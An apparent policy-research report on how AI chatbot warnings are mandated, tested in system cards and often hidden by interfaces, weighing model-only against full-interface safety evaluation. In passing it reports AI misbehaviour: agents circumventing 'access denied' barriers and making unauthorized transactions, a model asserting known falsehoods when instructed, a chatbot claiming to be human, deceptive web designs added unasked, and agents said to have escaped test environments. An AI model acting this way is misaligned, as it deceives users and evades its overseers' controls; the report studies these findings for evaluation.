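To work, a warning must be written, shown, noticed and acted on. Nearly all these rules require only the first two steps. The phrase "clear and conspicuous" in the state laws can extend to whether people notice the message. None of the rules requires a company to measure whether people act on it.

From July 2027, California will require operators of companion chatbots to report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. OpenAI cited a similar count in its defense against the Raine family's lawsuit. A higher count could mean that a chatbot has become better at recognizing distress or that more of its users are in distress, and the count doesn't measure whether anyone contacted those services.

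Regulators have practical reasons to require that a warning be present rather than that it change users' behavior. A company knows in advance what it has to do, and an inspector can see whether it has done it. A rule based on behavior would need agreement on what to measure, and a company could break the law because its users ignored a good warning. But a rule that only requires a warning to be present gives companies no reason to replace a weak warning with a better one, and they may do nothing more once they display the approved text.

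The rules also concern almost only fixed messages. Suppose a product shows DeepSeek's new banner in large type but folds away the model's list of symptoms that need urgent care. The product would satisfy the wording of the Italian commitments, and none of the disclosure rules described here would clearly forbid folding the list away. The remaining argument would be that doing so misleads people by omission. That argument is untested, but AGCM's view about later decisions on health would support it.

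### The dispute over mandatory reminders

Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argued in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in 2026 that reminders that a chatbot isn't human may be useless or even harmful. Many people who confide in a companion chatbot already know it isn't human, so they would learn nothing new from a reminder every three hours. In an earlier study, Laestadius and colleagues analyzed 582 Reddit posts about the companion app Replika and found that some users had become emotionally dependent on it and felt they had to look after its needs, even though Replika is openly sold as an AI.

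A reminder could make an isolated person feel worse by stressing that their main source of support isn't a person. *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact* (Yin, Jia and Wakslak, 2024) gives this some indirect support, since people felt less heard by a message when they believed it came from an AI. The finding can also be used to argue for reminders, because lawmakers want to weaken the pull of companion chatbots and the experiment suggests that a label can do so.

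Reminders may also encourage people to confide more. In *It's only a computer* (2014), Lucas, Gratch and colleagues had people talk to an animated interviewer. Those who believed a computer was running it were less afraid of revealing things about themselves than those who believed a person was. If reminders have the same effect, they could deepen the reliance they are supposed to limit. But confiding more isn't necessarily bad, especially if it helps the chatbot detect a crisis and respond well.

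Supporters of repeated reminders can argue that some users don't know they are talking to an AI. In 2025 Reuters reported on a cognitively impaired 76-year-old man from New Jersey who set out to meet a Meta chatbot that had assured him it was real, and who died after a fall on the way. The chat opened with a notice that AI generated the messages, but the chatbot's first few texts pushed it off the screen. A single notice at the start would satisfy the AI Act's deadline for disclosure, but it didn't protect him. Repeating the notice might have helped, but preventing the chatbot from claiming to be real would have been a more direct remedy.

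The reminder to take a break has a different purpose, and people can benefit from it even if they know they're talking to a machine. Online gambling provides some evidence of how often such reminders work. Auer, Malischnig and Griffiths (2014) studied a casino website that began showing a pop-up after 1,000 slot machine games in a row. Nine times as many players stopped at that point as before, but only in about 1% of the sessions that reached it. Break reminders may work about as rarely in a companion app, and a teenager who chats for 20 minutes at a time, ten times a day, may never see one.

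None of this research tested the reminders that California and New York now require, so the claims that they harm people and that they help are both plausible guesses. A reminder could help someone who is confused but hurt someone who is lonely.

Operators could run the missing experiment on whether reminders help users, but New York's law bars them from withholding the reminder from a comparison group. They could still compare different wordings there, or run the trial in a state without such a law. If they recorded how long people stay, how they feel afterwards and whether they contact anyone else, lawmakers would learn much more than they would from a count of reminders shown.

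## What AI safety evaluations test today

Although the disclosure rules don't require it, the leading AI companies test their models at length before release and publish many of the results in documents called system cards. Most of these tests can't reveal whether an interface weakens a model's caveats or its requests for approval, because they score the model's text without showing it to users on a screen.

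Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), both from September, give enough detail to check this. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) cover the successors that the companies released in November.

### Three versions of the same AI

Test results under the same model name can refer to three different things. The first is the bare model, which receives only a question. The second is the model with product instructions, which also receives text that an app sends before each conversation. The third is the consumer product, which adds filters, monitoring, a user interface and default settings.

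Anthropic tested these versions of Fable 5.1:

| Test | Version | Who or what supplied the user's messages |
|---|---|---|
| Single requests, harmful and harmless | Bare, and with the instructions of claude.ai (Anthropic's consumer chatbot) | A fixed set of prompts |
| Conversations about suicide, self-harm and child safety | Bare, and with claude.ai's instructions | An AI model playing the user |
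| Political even-handedness | Bare, and with claude.ai's instructions | A fixed set of prompts |
| Demographic bias | Bare | A fixed set of questions |
| Malicious coding requests | With Claude Code's instructions and tools | A fixed set of prompts |
| Help with cyberattacks | With the extra safeguards of the public version | Outside specialists and automated attackers |

OpenAI made different choices for GPT-6 Astra:

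| Test | Version | Who or what supplied the user's messages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests in chat | Without system-level safeguards | Difficult examples modeled on real conversations |
| Safety of users under 18 | With protections for that age group | Difficult examples derived from real use |
| Jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals) | Without production safeguards | Automated attackers |
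| Mental health conversations | Not stated | Simulated users |
| Factual errors | Not stated | Real conversations in which users had flagged an error |
| Honesty about its own work | Without OpenAI's standard developer instructions | Constructed tasks |
| Office work by agents | With and without rules on asking for approval | Constructed tasks |

No company in these tests showed ordinary users the finished screen and recorded what they did next. Even for the results labeled "claude.ai", Anthropic ran the tests without the real-time checks and later monitoring that it applies to live conversations. The graders assessed only the model's words, so a referral to a helpline would earn the same score whether the website printed it in bold or collapsed it out of view.

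There are good reasons to test a bare model. Anthropic says leaving out claude.ai's instructions lets it see the model's "underlying tendencies" more clearly. Those tendencies matter when a filter fails, or when another company builds an app on the model without adding its own protections.

The *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) by SecureBio, an outside tester of biological risks, compares versions of the same model with different safeguards. An early version without the system-level filters for biology rarely refused requests on a test about evading screening, while versions with full production safeguards refused them all. After SecureBio reported the gap, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request even without the filters. Testing only the finished product would have missed the model's weakness, but the early version's results on their own would have made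 the product look unsafe.

### How much a product's instructions change the results

Anthropic's card allows an unusually direct comparison, because the company ran many of the same tests on the same model with and without claude.ai's instructions:

| Fable 5.1's performance | Bare model | With claude.ai's instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Single harmful requests handled harmlessly | 94.67% | 99.53% |
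| Appropriate throughout conversations on suicide and self-harm | 60% | 94% |
| Appropriate throughout conversations on child safety | 84% | 100% |
| Appropriate throughout conversations on election integrity | 90% | 88% |

The instructions cut the failure rate on suicide and self-harm from 40% to 6%. The margins of error are wide (14 and 7 percentage points), about what roughly 50 conversations would give, but the difference is far too large to be chance. The other Claude models in the comparison improved by 21 to 42 points. The instructions made no clear difference on elections. They also slightly raised refusals of harmless single requests, from zero to 0.34%.

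The product layer can add a great deal of protection as well as remove it, and it can change which model looks safest. Without claude.ai's instructions, Fable 5.1 did worst on single harmful requests of the five Claude models that Anthropic compared. With them, it nearly tied for first, at 99.53% against 99.54% for Fable 5.

Anthropic wrote some of these instructions to address problems its experts had found. The model tended to acknowledge that self-harm can bring relief, so before launch the company added text that steers it away from describing self-harm as effective, which partly solved the problem. This is a sensible fix, but it applies only to Anthropic's own product. A person in distress who uses another company's app built on the same model has this protection only if that company wrote similar instructions, which Anthropic encourages developers to do.

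Instructions can also make a model less safe. Anthropic reports that the new model was less honest under pressure than its recent predecessors. It more often followed instructions to assert things it knew to be false when it judged the falsehoods fairly harmless. The wording of a company's instructions can therefore undo some of the honesty that training produced, even before anyone designs the interface.

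### Scores for text that nobody has to find

OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than earlier models to add "excessive or unnecessarily judgmental caveats", and counts this as an improvement. It probably is, but OpenAI's test doesn't measure whether users see the caveats that remain.

HealthBench Professional, a test of answers for clinicians, shows how a score can treat all text as equally visible. Graders award points when an answer meets set criteria. Because longer answers have more chances to do so, OpenAI subtracts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters and scored 68.2 before the adjustment:

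68.2 − 1.47 × (3,185 − 2,000) / 500 ≈ 64.7

A 250-character caveat in every answer would lower the result by about 0.7 points, unless the caveat earned points. That gives developers a reason to keep caveats short and useful. But under the formula, a warning in the last sentence earns as much as the same warning in the first, even though an answer of 3,185 characters is about 500 words, far more than fits on a phone screen.

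OpenAI's test of factual errors does draw on real use of the product. It replays conversations that users of earlier models had flagged as wrong, then checks whether the new model makes the same mistake or any other. But users can flag only the errors they notice, so the test probably leaves out conversations in which the interface hid the model's doubts and the user believed a wrong answer.

OpenAI also breaks the model's search tool and checks whether the final message reports that the model couldn't search. Astra failed this test a tenth as often as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This is progress in the model's safety behavior, but a product that summarizes the message could still leave out the failed search.

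### Simulated users

Both companies use AI models to play people in distress. Anthropic's policy experts describe a user's personality, aims and tactics, and Claude Opus 4.6 then writes the user's side of the conversation. OpenAI also lets conversations develop in response to the model's answers, to find problems that appear only after many messages. In its lawsuit, the Raine family accuses OpenAI of relying almost entirely on single-message tests for an earlier model, a serious gap that these longer tests address.

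OpenAI's and Anthropic's scores aren't comparable. OpenAI reports the share of the model's messages that comply with its policies, whereas Anthropic reports the share of conversations with no lapse. Suppose each of a model's 20 replies in a conversation has an independent 98% chance of being safe. OpenAI's method would give 98%, and Anthropic's would give 0.98²⁰, or about 67%.

Tests with simulated users can't show whether a person would notice a warning, because a simulated user processes every word it receives. A person might skim, leave a panel closed or miss a line of gray type. Grading is often automated too. For example, OpenAI used language models to grade its 2025 tests on emotional reliance and mental health.

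Some tests of dangerous capabilities do involve people. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on Anthropic's November system card, quotes a passage about expert teams that used the newer model for difficult scientific tasks. The teams reported "significant operational issues", which Anthropic attributed partly to particular product surfaces and tools. An awkward interface may therefore have made the model look less capable than it was. But the exercise was designed to measure how much the model could help experts, not whether users notice safety messages.

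### Agents that ask for approval

OpenAI tested agents with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions in workplace applications such as email, web browsing and sales software. It ran each model with and without a confirmation policy, a set of instructions on when to stop and get the user's approval. The policy is on by default for users.

The policy made a large difference to GPT-5.6 Sol, cutting unintended outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0% and unauthorized transactions from 38.0% to 7.4%. Astra already had low rates of both, and they fell only from 3.4% to 3.0% and from 6.8% to 4.3%. How much safety a product loses by leaving out such instructions therefore depends on the model it uses.

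These results show that the policy makes agents behave better, but not that people would answer the agents' questions well. If users caught bad purchases at the rate testers in Anthropic's coding study caught a planted dangerous command (13.6%), most of those purchases would still go through, with the user's approval. OpenAI's test doesn't vary the button's wording, the default answer or the number of earlier requests.

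In another OpenAI test, "Respecting Warnings", the warnings are shown to an AI agent rather than the user. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around barriers such as "access denied" messages in 64% of runs, and Astra did so in 19%.

### DarkBench and manipulative text

*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tests chatbots' answers for dark patterns, using 660 prompts in six categories. Three of the categories are brand bias (favoring the developer's own products), user retention (encouraging the user to see the chatbot as a friend), and sneaking (changing the meaning of a text while claiming only to rephrase it). The other three are flattery and undue agreement, claims to human qualities, and harmful content. Another AI model judges whether each answer contains the dark pattern being tested.

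Shi and colleagues object that this method leaves out users, so it can't show whether people notice a manipulation, how they interpret it, or why they dismiss it. In their own small study, people often missed flattery and excessive politeness because these resembled how chatbots normally talk.

DarkBench does not test the interface, so a model can get a perfect score even if it is used in a manipulative product. Suppose someone asks which AI subscription to buy, and the model gives a fair comparison that recommends a cheaper competitor. The app could show only the first paragraph, hide the recommendation behind a button and place a preselected offer for its own subscription underneath. The model would still pass DarkBench's test for brand bias because its answer was fair. Similarly, a companion chatbot could accept a goodbye politely while the app sends notifications all evening to bring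 the user back.

Ibrahim and colleagues illustrate the difference with a study by Zhang and colleagues. People who wanted to keep their ChatGPT conversations out of training had to either give up their chat history or find a request form hidden in a help page. None of the participants found the form. A test of ChatGPT's answers would have missed this obstacle unless someone had thought to ask about it.

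The model may also write the interface. Shi and colleagues cite research in which ChatGPT added deceptive elements to web designs without being asked to or warning the user. DarkBench's prompts concern conversation, so they don't cover the buttons and countdowns that a model might add to a website it designs for someone.

### A trial with 1,298 people

The best evidence that tests of a model alone can mislead comes from a randomized trial reported in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026). The researchers gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical situations, drawn from a set of ten, and asked what might be wrong and what they would do, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. They randomly assigned each person to use one of three AI models (OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's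 Command R+) or any other source the person liked.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the full description | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Less than 34.5% | Less than 44.2% |

People with an AI did no better on either question than people without one. Accuracy in naming a condition was about 60 percentage points lower when a person had to describe the case to the model, read its replies and reach a conclusion than when the model received the complete case. The trial didn't compare different screens, so it doesn't show that the interface caused the drop.

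Some people left out important symptoms, so the model worked from an incomplete case. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two thirds or more of the conversations. So more than half of the drop came after that point, when people often failed to pick the right condition out of several or remember it in their final answer.

Layout may have contributed to this last loss. A clearer list of possible conditions, or a highlighted line on when to call an ambulance, might have helped. But the trial measures the effect of interaction as a whole, so it can't show how much came from layout.

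Bean and colleagues also replaced the human participants with simulated patients, and found that the simulations didn't predict how real people would fail. This is a serious problem for the mental health tests that Anthropic and OpenAI run with simulated users. Those tests can still reveal bad behavior, since a model that responds badly to a simulated user will probably respond badly to some real ones. But a good result is less reassuring, because simulated users may lack the habits of real users that cause trouble.

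The models used in the trial are now old. Newer ones may ask better questions and so draw out some of the symptoms that people forget to mention. But a higher score on a medical exam wouldn't show whether people also make better use of the replies.

### Frameworks that include the user

In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023), Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues at Google DeepMind divided evaluation into three layers. The capability layer covers what an AI system produces, the human interaction layer covers what happens when people use it, and the systemic impact layer covers its effects on society, the economy and the environment. They found that most existing evaluations belonged to the capability layer.

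A capability test for a medical caveat would check whether the model writes it. An interaction test would check whether a reader notices it and sees a doctor. A systemic study might measure whether clinics receive fewer patients with serious symptoms after an AI product becomes popular. These tests can easily miss how the product displays the caveat. If researchers run an interaction study in their own plain chat window, they include users but leave out the company's "Show more" button, which could hide the caveat.

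The framework has had mixed success in practice. Bean's trial and Anthropic's experiment with planted commands are both interaction studies. But the safety scores in the two September system cards come mainly from the capability layer, three years after Weidinger and colleagues published their proposal.

Ibrahim and colleagues focused on the interface. They searched for research on harmful designs in AI products and ended up with only 27 articles, seven of them about conversational systems. They then proposed a model, Design-Enhanced Control of AI systems (DECAI). It draws on control theory, the study of systems that adjust themselves through feedback, as a thermostat does when it measures a room's temperature and turns the heating on or off.

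In DECAI, the interface presents the AI's output to the user and also turns the user's behavior into input for the AI. One of the paper's two case studies concerns recommendation systems in social media feeds. The loop works like this:

1. The system selects a post or video, and the interface displays it.
2. The user watches it, scrolls past it or reacts to it.
3. The interface records some of that behavior as a signal of interest.
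4. The system uses the signal to choose what comes next.

A design feature can distort this loop at the second or third step. If videos start automatically and someone falls asleep, the app may record an hour of interest in a subject the person never chose. The next day's feed will contain more of it. An audit that fed the algorithm accurate preferences would miss the problem, because the interface introduces the error when it collects those preferences.

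By the same reasoning, folding could eventually change the model itself. Suppose a chatbot's users rate answers, the app folds most caveats away, and the company trains its next model on the ratings. Users would have little reason to reward a caveat they never saw but might still penalize the extra length, so the next model could write fewer caveats. This is only a hypothesis, but it is testable, and Ibrahim and colleagues designed DECAI to produce testable hypotheses. None of the company tests described above follows DECAI.

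In 2024, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), a program that evaluates complete applications at three levels. Model testing checks whether an application does what its developer intends. In red teaming, people try to make it break its rules. In field testing, people use it as they ordinarily would, and researchers study the effects.

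NIST has so far run ARIA only as a pilot, with three low-risk scenarios: discussing television shows without giving away the plot, planning meals for people with particular dietary needs, and giving travel advice. The main result was the Contextual Robustness Index, a way of measuring such applications that combines reviewers' judgments of the conversations with the testers' own answers to questionnaires. The testers' answers matter because only the person who used the meal planner can report having missed an allergy warning that a reviewer can see in the transcript.

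The pilot can't show how a medical chatbot or a coding agent would perform, since people behave differently when a mistake could hurt them. Field testing would detect a caveat that the interface had folded out of view only if testers used the company's own app, with the same screens and default settings that customers get.

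## Whether safety evaluations should cover the deployed interface

A full-interface evaluation tests the safety of a product as people use it, including its screens and default settings. The leading companies' system cards contain almost no such evaluations. Critics of model-only testing want to change that. Some of their arguments are much better than others, and there are serious objections to their position.

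### Scores that don't carry over to the product

The simplest argument for testing the deployed interface is that people use products, while most published scores come from a model's API. For *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent the same questions to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through their APIs and websites between March and May 2026. The websites scored 3.4 percentage points lower on average across seven systems and nine benchmarks (standard sets of test questions).

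The largest gap between the website and the API was on a test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, where Claude Haiku 4.5 did 28.4 points worse on the website. The test presents a personal dispute in two versions, with right and wrong reversed, and counts how often the model sides with the writer in both. Model rankings also changed, with GPT-5.4 Thinking beating GPT-5.3 Instant on a test of social bias through the API but losing to it on the website. Adding leaked versions of the websites' hidden instructions to the API requests reduced the typical accuracy gap, regardless of direction, only from 6.5 to 6.4 points.

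The deployed product can also be safer than the API. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026), an AI model played a user drawn to delusions, conspiracy theories or fringe science in 56 conversations of 20 turns each. ChatGPT-4o referred this user to outside help 40 times as often on the website as through the API, but ChatGPT-5 behaved slightly worse on the website. The ratios are rough because each combination of model and interface had only 14 conversations.

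Neither team could confirm that the website and the API ran exactly the same model, so part of the gap may come from differences between models. This uncertainty makes the gap harder to explain, but it makes little difference to someone who picks a chatbot by its published safety score.

These comparisons show that the product layer changes the text of the answers, but they reveal much less about display. Wang and colleagues stripped the websites' answers to plain text before grading them. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) does report a difference in display. ChatGPT's website puts some sources in the answer and others in a collapsible "More" panel, whereas the API returns only the sources in the text. But software collected the responses, so the study doesn't show whether people would open the panel.

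A second argument is that a model's score can rise while its users lose protection. In the earlier illustration, a model wrote a needed caveat 90% of the time, and 18% of users acted on it. Suppose the company releases a new version that writes the caveat 95% of the time, but also collapses the end of each answer, so that only 30% of users see that part. The published score rises 5 points, but the share of users who act on the caveat falls to 0.95 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 5.7%.

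Companies also cite the advice their models write when they defend their products, as Google and Mistral did. The public will take such statements as claims that the products protect users, so a company that makes them ought to know how much of that advice people see without clicking.

### Safety as a property of the model

The best-known argument for looking beyond the model is *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They use the example of phishing emails, which trick people into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email can read like ordinary office correspondence, because the harmful part is the web page behind the link, which the model never sees. A model could therefore refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that, with a few exceptions, nobody can answer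 a safety question about a model without specifying where and how people will use it.

Their essay is mainly about misuse, so it doesn't settle the question of caveats. It explicitly leaves out overreliance on flawed medical or legal advice and says studying models makes sense for that problem. This is fair, since a model that gives wrong answers will mislead people in any interface.

The central point still applies, because a model that writes a caveat about dizziness has no information about whether the app will collapse it. Display is also easier to test, because a company knows what its own screens look like, while no evaluator can know in advance what a criminal will do with an email.

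In *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024), Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who works on AI policy, objects to the claim in Narayanan and Kapoor's title. O'Keefe argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. The disagreement is smaller than the titles suggest, because Narayanan and Kapoor accept that models should refuse to produce sexual images of children, which are harmful however they are used.

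O'Keefe's version is more useful here because it lets the answer differ by behavior. Testing the model alone captures most of the value of a refusal but much less of the value of a caveat.

### Frequent redesigns, outside apps and the cost of trials

Interfaces change faster than researchers can study them. Google changed AI Overviews repeatedly in 2026, and some changes reached desktop computers but not phones. Results from a test in March may not apply to the interface people use in April.

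Models also change between tests, though, and companies test them anyway. Kirgis and colleagues compared their results for ChatGPT-5's API from October 2025 with an earlier benchmark's results from August. The model showed roughly ten times as much bad behavior as good in August, but by October the ratio had reversed under the same model name. The sensible response is to repeat inexpensive tests often and print the date, device and app version beside each result. Outsiders will still miss designs that a company shows to only a small share of its users, so the company has to do some of this testing itself.

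A model developer also can't inspect the thousands of outside products that may run on its model. *Beyond Her* (2026), a paper on role-play companion chatbots, proposes dividing the work to address a similar problem. Model developers would test how safety changes across a wide range of personas and disclose the failures, while each companion platform would audit the personas and kinds of conversation it runs.

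The same division could work for screens. The model's developer could test a few common ways apps display an answer, such as a 60-word preview or a one-line summary, and publish how often each one loses the caveat. It could also train the model to tag its caveats so that an app's software can recognize and keep them. The company behind the app would then check its own screens, which even a two-person startup can do by looking at its app on a phone.

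Trials with people are slow and costly. By the time Bean's trial of medical chatbots appeared, newer models had replaced the ones it tested. These are good reasons to run few trials, but evaluators can find many display failures, such as a warning hidden behind a button, without participants. A result about layout may also stay useful longer than a result about one model, since reading habits probably change more slowly than models do.

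### Tests that don't depend on typography

Some of the most important safety tests check whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, break into a company's network or deceive the people testing it. The results don't depend on what a user sees, such as the size of the font.

The danger can also arise before there is a product. *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance* (Korzekwa, 2023) criticizes many policy proposals for failing to confront "the technical and strategic realities of safely creating powerful AI". A caveat in a consumer app would not have stopped the AI agents that, according to the UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), broke out of test environments and accessed government systems.

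The objection is right about these tests, with one exception. Some plans for controlling AI agents rely on a person to approve risky actions. If a company's safety argument includes that person, its tests have to cover the approval screen. They also have to account for how many requests the person has already clicked through, which made a large difference in Anthropic's coding study.

Saying that alignment evaluations should include the interface is different from saying that someone should test the interface before release, and the second claim is much easier to defend. Alignment evaluations test whether a model behaves as its developers intend, including when it could get away with doing otherwise. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) draws a similar distinction. In its terms, traditional safety engineering is "downstream" because it assesses a system in its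 context of use, such as the roads, speed limits and weather that a self-driving car will meet. Work on the most advanced models is mostly "upstream" and looks at dangers that aren't specific to one application, such as a model's ability to evade human control.

Finding out whether readers miss a caveat in a collapsed section requires experience in observing how people use software, and an alignment team may not have it. Giving that team the job could also take time away from tests for deception, which nobody else is likely to run. The team only needs to describe its scores as measures of what the model writes, and give the product team a list of the behaviors that depend on how the interface displays the output.

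### Who is at fault when a warning goes missing

If safety depends on both the model and the product, the model's developer and the product's developer can blame each other. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that people hold on to the idea that safety is a property of the model partly because it makes it clear who is accountable. They admit that without this idea, responsibility for misuse becomes "extremely messy".

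Testing both the model and the interface should make it easier to find out why a caveat is missing. An evaluator can save the model's full output and a screenshot. If the caveat is in the output but not on the screen, the app failed to show it. If it isn't in the output, the cause is either the model's training or the app's instructions, and running the model again without those instructions will usually show which.

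Contracts can still shift liability to someone else. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), by the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, criticizes the freedom of large developers to pass liability on to the companies that deploy their systems. It calls for responsibility to fall on whoever is best able to prevent the harm. By that standard, the app's maker should answer for a caveat that the interface folds out of view, and the model's developer should answer for a caveat that the model left out without being told to. Harder cases will remain, such as the Character.AI chats in which a label and the chatbot's own messages allegedly contradicted each other.

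### How regulators test medical devices

Makers of medical devices already test whole interfaces. The US Food and Drug Administration reviews many devices before they go on sale, and its guidance *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016) describes the testing the agency expects when a mistake in using a device could cause serious harm. The guidance counts packaging, labels and instructions as part of the user interface, along with the screen and buttons. An international standard, IEC 62366-1, sets out a similar process.

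The table summarizes the FDA's approach to the final round of testing and suggests an equivalent for a chatbot that answers health questions.

| | Medical device | Health chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | At least 15 people from each distinct group of intended users, normally excluding the maker's employees | For example, 15 adults with no medical training and 15 people over 70 |
| Tasks | Every critical task, meaning one that could cause serious harm if someone does it wrong or skips it | Deciding whether a set of symptoms needs urgent care |
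| Version | The final design, in realistic conditions | The public app on a phone, with its default settings |
| Labels and warnings | Questions that check whether participants understand them | Asking readers whom the caveat applies to |
| Failure | A mistake, near miss or difficulty on a critical task | A reader with urgent symptoms decides to stay at home |

The guidance sets no passing score. If two of 15 people give themselves the wrong dose, the FDA expects the maker to find out why each mistake happened, judge how much harm it could cause, and consider whether a better design would prevent it, rather than just report a success rate of 87%. Under the guidance, the maker should first try to remove the hazard, then add a protective feature such as an automatic cutoff, and rely on warnings, labels and training only for the risk that remains.

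A maker that changes a device already on the market can limit the new test to the tasks the change affects. This partly answers the complaint about frequent redesigns. A chatbot company that moves its source links wouldn't have to test its crisis messages again unless the move pushed those messages off the screen.

The comparison has limits. A glucose meter has one purpose, so its maker can list the critical tasks, but people ask a general chatbot about almost anything. Most general chatbots also fall outside medical device rules. The All-Party Parliamentary Group on Artificial Intelligence (2026), an informal group of British MPs and peers, heard evidence that the greatest risks in mental health AI come from products just outside those rules, which the public uses "as if they were therapists". A company could adopt the FDA's method voluntarily, but currently has little legal reason to.

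### Automated checks and small usability tests

A company could cover most display failures by running automated checks continuously, testing with small groups after major redesigns, and saving randomized trials for the riskiest uses. These methods test different things. *Bringing robustness to end-user programming* (2026) separates three properties of a safe interface: the system makes the relevant information available, users perceive it, and they interpret it correctly. Software can check whether the information is available, but checking the other two properties requires tests with people.

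For the automated check, a program opens the app at common phone and desktop screen sizes and asks a fixed set of questions. It saves the model's full text and a picture of the first screen. A second program then looks for the safety message in both. The check fails if the message is in the text but isn't visible without a click. The second program has to work from what appears on the screen, not from the page's code, which may include text that is hidden until the user clicks.

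The same program can record type size and contrast. The Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, a widely used standard for readable pages, set a minimum contrast ratio of 4.5 to 1 for ordinary text. The questions should include some that need no warning, because otherwise a company could pass by putting a warning at the top of every answer.

Such a check is affordable even for outsiders. Wang and colleagues released a tool that puts questions to chatbots through their websites, although someone would have to adapt it to preserve the layout. To avoid burdening the sites, they sent at most 150 questions every three hours. At that pace, 300 questions at two screen sizes would take about 12 hours. If the message were visible in all 300 answers at one size, the true failure rate for questions of that kind would probably be below 1%. (With no failures in n independent tries, the upper limit at 95%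 confidence is roughly 3/n.)

Users may not read a message even when it is visible, so after a major redesign the company would watch people use the new version. A researcher would give about 15 people from each main user group a situation to deal with, such as a friend who has been dizzy several times a day, without hinting that the test concerns warnings. The researcher would note what they read and open, then ask what they would tell the friend to do. For a coding agent, the task could include a planted dangerous command, as in Anthropic's study.

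A test with 15 participants will usually find common problems but miss rare ones. If a design misleads 20% of users, the chance that it misleads at least one participant is 1 − 0.8¹⁵, or about 96%. The chance falls to 54% for a design that misleads 5% of users, and to 14% for one that misleads 1%. Fifteen people are far too few to measure how often a problem occurs or to tell which of two decent designs works better.

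### How many people a trial needs

A randomized trial can answer that last question. It makes sense where missing a message could harm someone's health or lose them their savings, and where designers disagree about which screen protects people better.

Suppose 30% of people with worrying symptoms seek care after reading an answer on the current screen. The company wants to know whether showing the caveat in plain view would raise that to 40%. It randomly assigns people to one of the two screens and keeps the model's answer identical. The number needed in each group is approximately:

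n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.6) / (0.4 − 0.3)² ≈ 353

The 1.96 corresponds to 5% significance, a 5% chance of wrongly finding a difference if the screens were equally good. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the 10-point rise if it is real. The trial therefore needs about 350 people in each group, or 700 in all. If a fifth of them can't be reached afterwards, the company should recruit about 440 for each.

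Smaller effects need many more people:

| Change the trial should detect | People per group |
|---|---|
| From 30% to 40% | about 350 |
| From 30% to 35% | about 1,370 |
| From 30% to 32% | about 8,380 |
| From 2% to 3% | about 3,820 |

The last row is closer to what a fixed disclaimer might achieve, which helps explain why small experiments on disclaimers so often find nothing.

These numbers include only people to whom the caveat applies. If one in ten readers of the dizziness answer has symptoms that call for a doctor, the company would need 3,500 ordinary readers in each group to get 350 with such symptoms. It could instead recruit people who have those symptoms, or give volunteers an invented case. Invented cases are much cheaper, but they measure what people say they would do rather than what they do.

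A screen that frightened everyone into seeking care would pass this trial, even though not everyone needs care. Researchers should therefore include people who can safely stay at home and count how many of them seek care.

A company with millions of users could quickly enroll 700 of them in an experiment, much as LendingClub's expert ran one on real loan applicants. The company would still have to ask participants later whether they saw a doctor, because the app doesn't record that. It shouldn't hide a caveat from people who would otherwise have seen it, but it can compare its current screen with a more protective one.

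### Who should run and publish the tests

Companies are best placed to run the automated checks and usability tests because only they can see every version of their screens before release. But they have a reason to prefer an uncluttered answer that pleases users. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend that outside groups lead testing for misuse, because a developer may be better off not discovering a danger it can't fix. That reason is weaker for display problems, which may take only an afternoon to fix. A company might still find a problem and decide not to fix it because the fix would reduce engagement too much.

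Outside auditors also face practical difficulties. Wang and colleagues warn that a platform's terms of service may forbid automated use of its website, even for research. Kirgis and colleagues had assistants copy messages back and forth by hand, and they ask companies to provide programmable access that behaves as much like the consumer product as possible. That would help auditors test the text of responses, but testing the layout requires the real screens, so they would also need permission to automate use of the interface.

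In Britain, politicians have begun to call for checks of this general kind, and the government's position favors them in principle. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament, the minister Narayan (2026) says that most AI systems should be regulated "at the point of use", which is where people encounter the interface. But a general chatbot has no single point of use and no obvious regulator.

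In a Commons exchange in May 2026, recorded by Westminster Brief, a minister said the government had taken powers to bring unregulated chatbots under rules on illegal content. An interface that hides a medical caveat does not break those rules. The Labour MP Anneliese Dodds pointed out that pre-release analysis of models by the AI Security Institute, the government's testing body, had not prevented the chatbot Grok from producing over 3 million sexualized images. Her example concerns what a product was allowed to generate, not how it displayed a warning, but it also illustrates the weakness of checking only the model.

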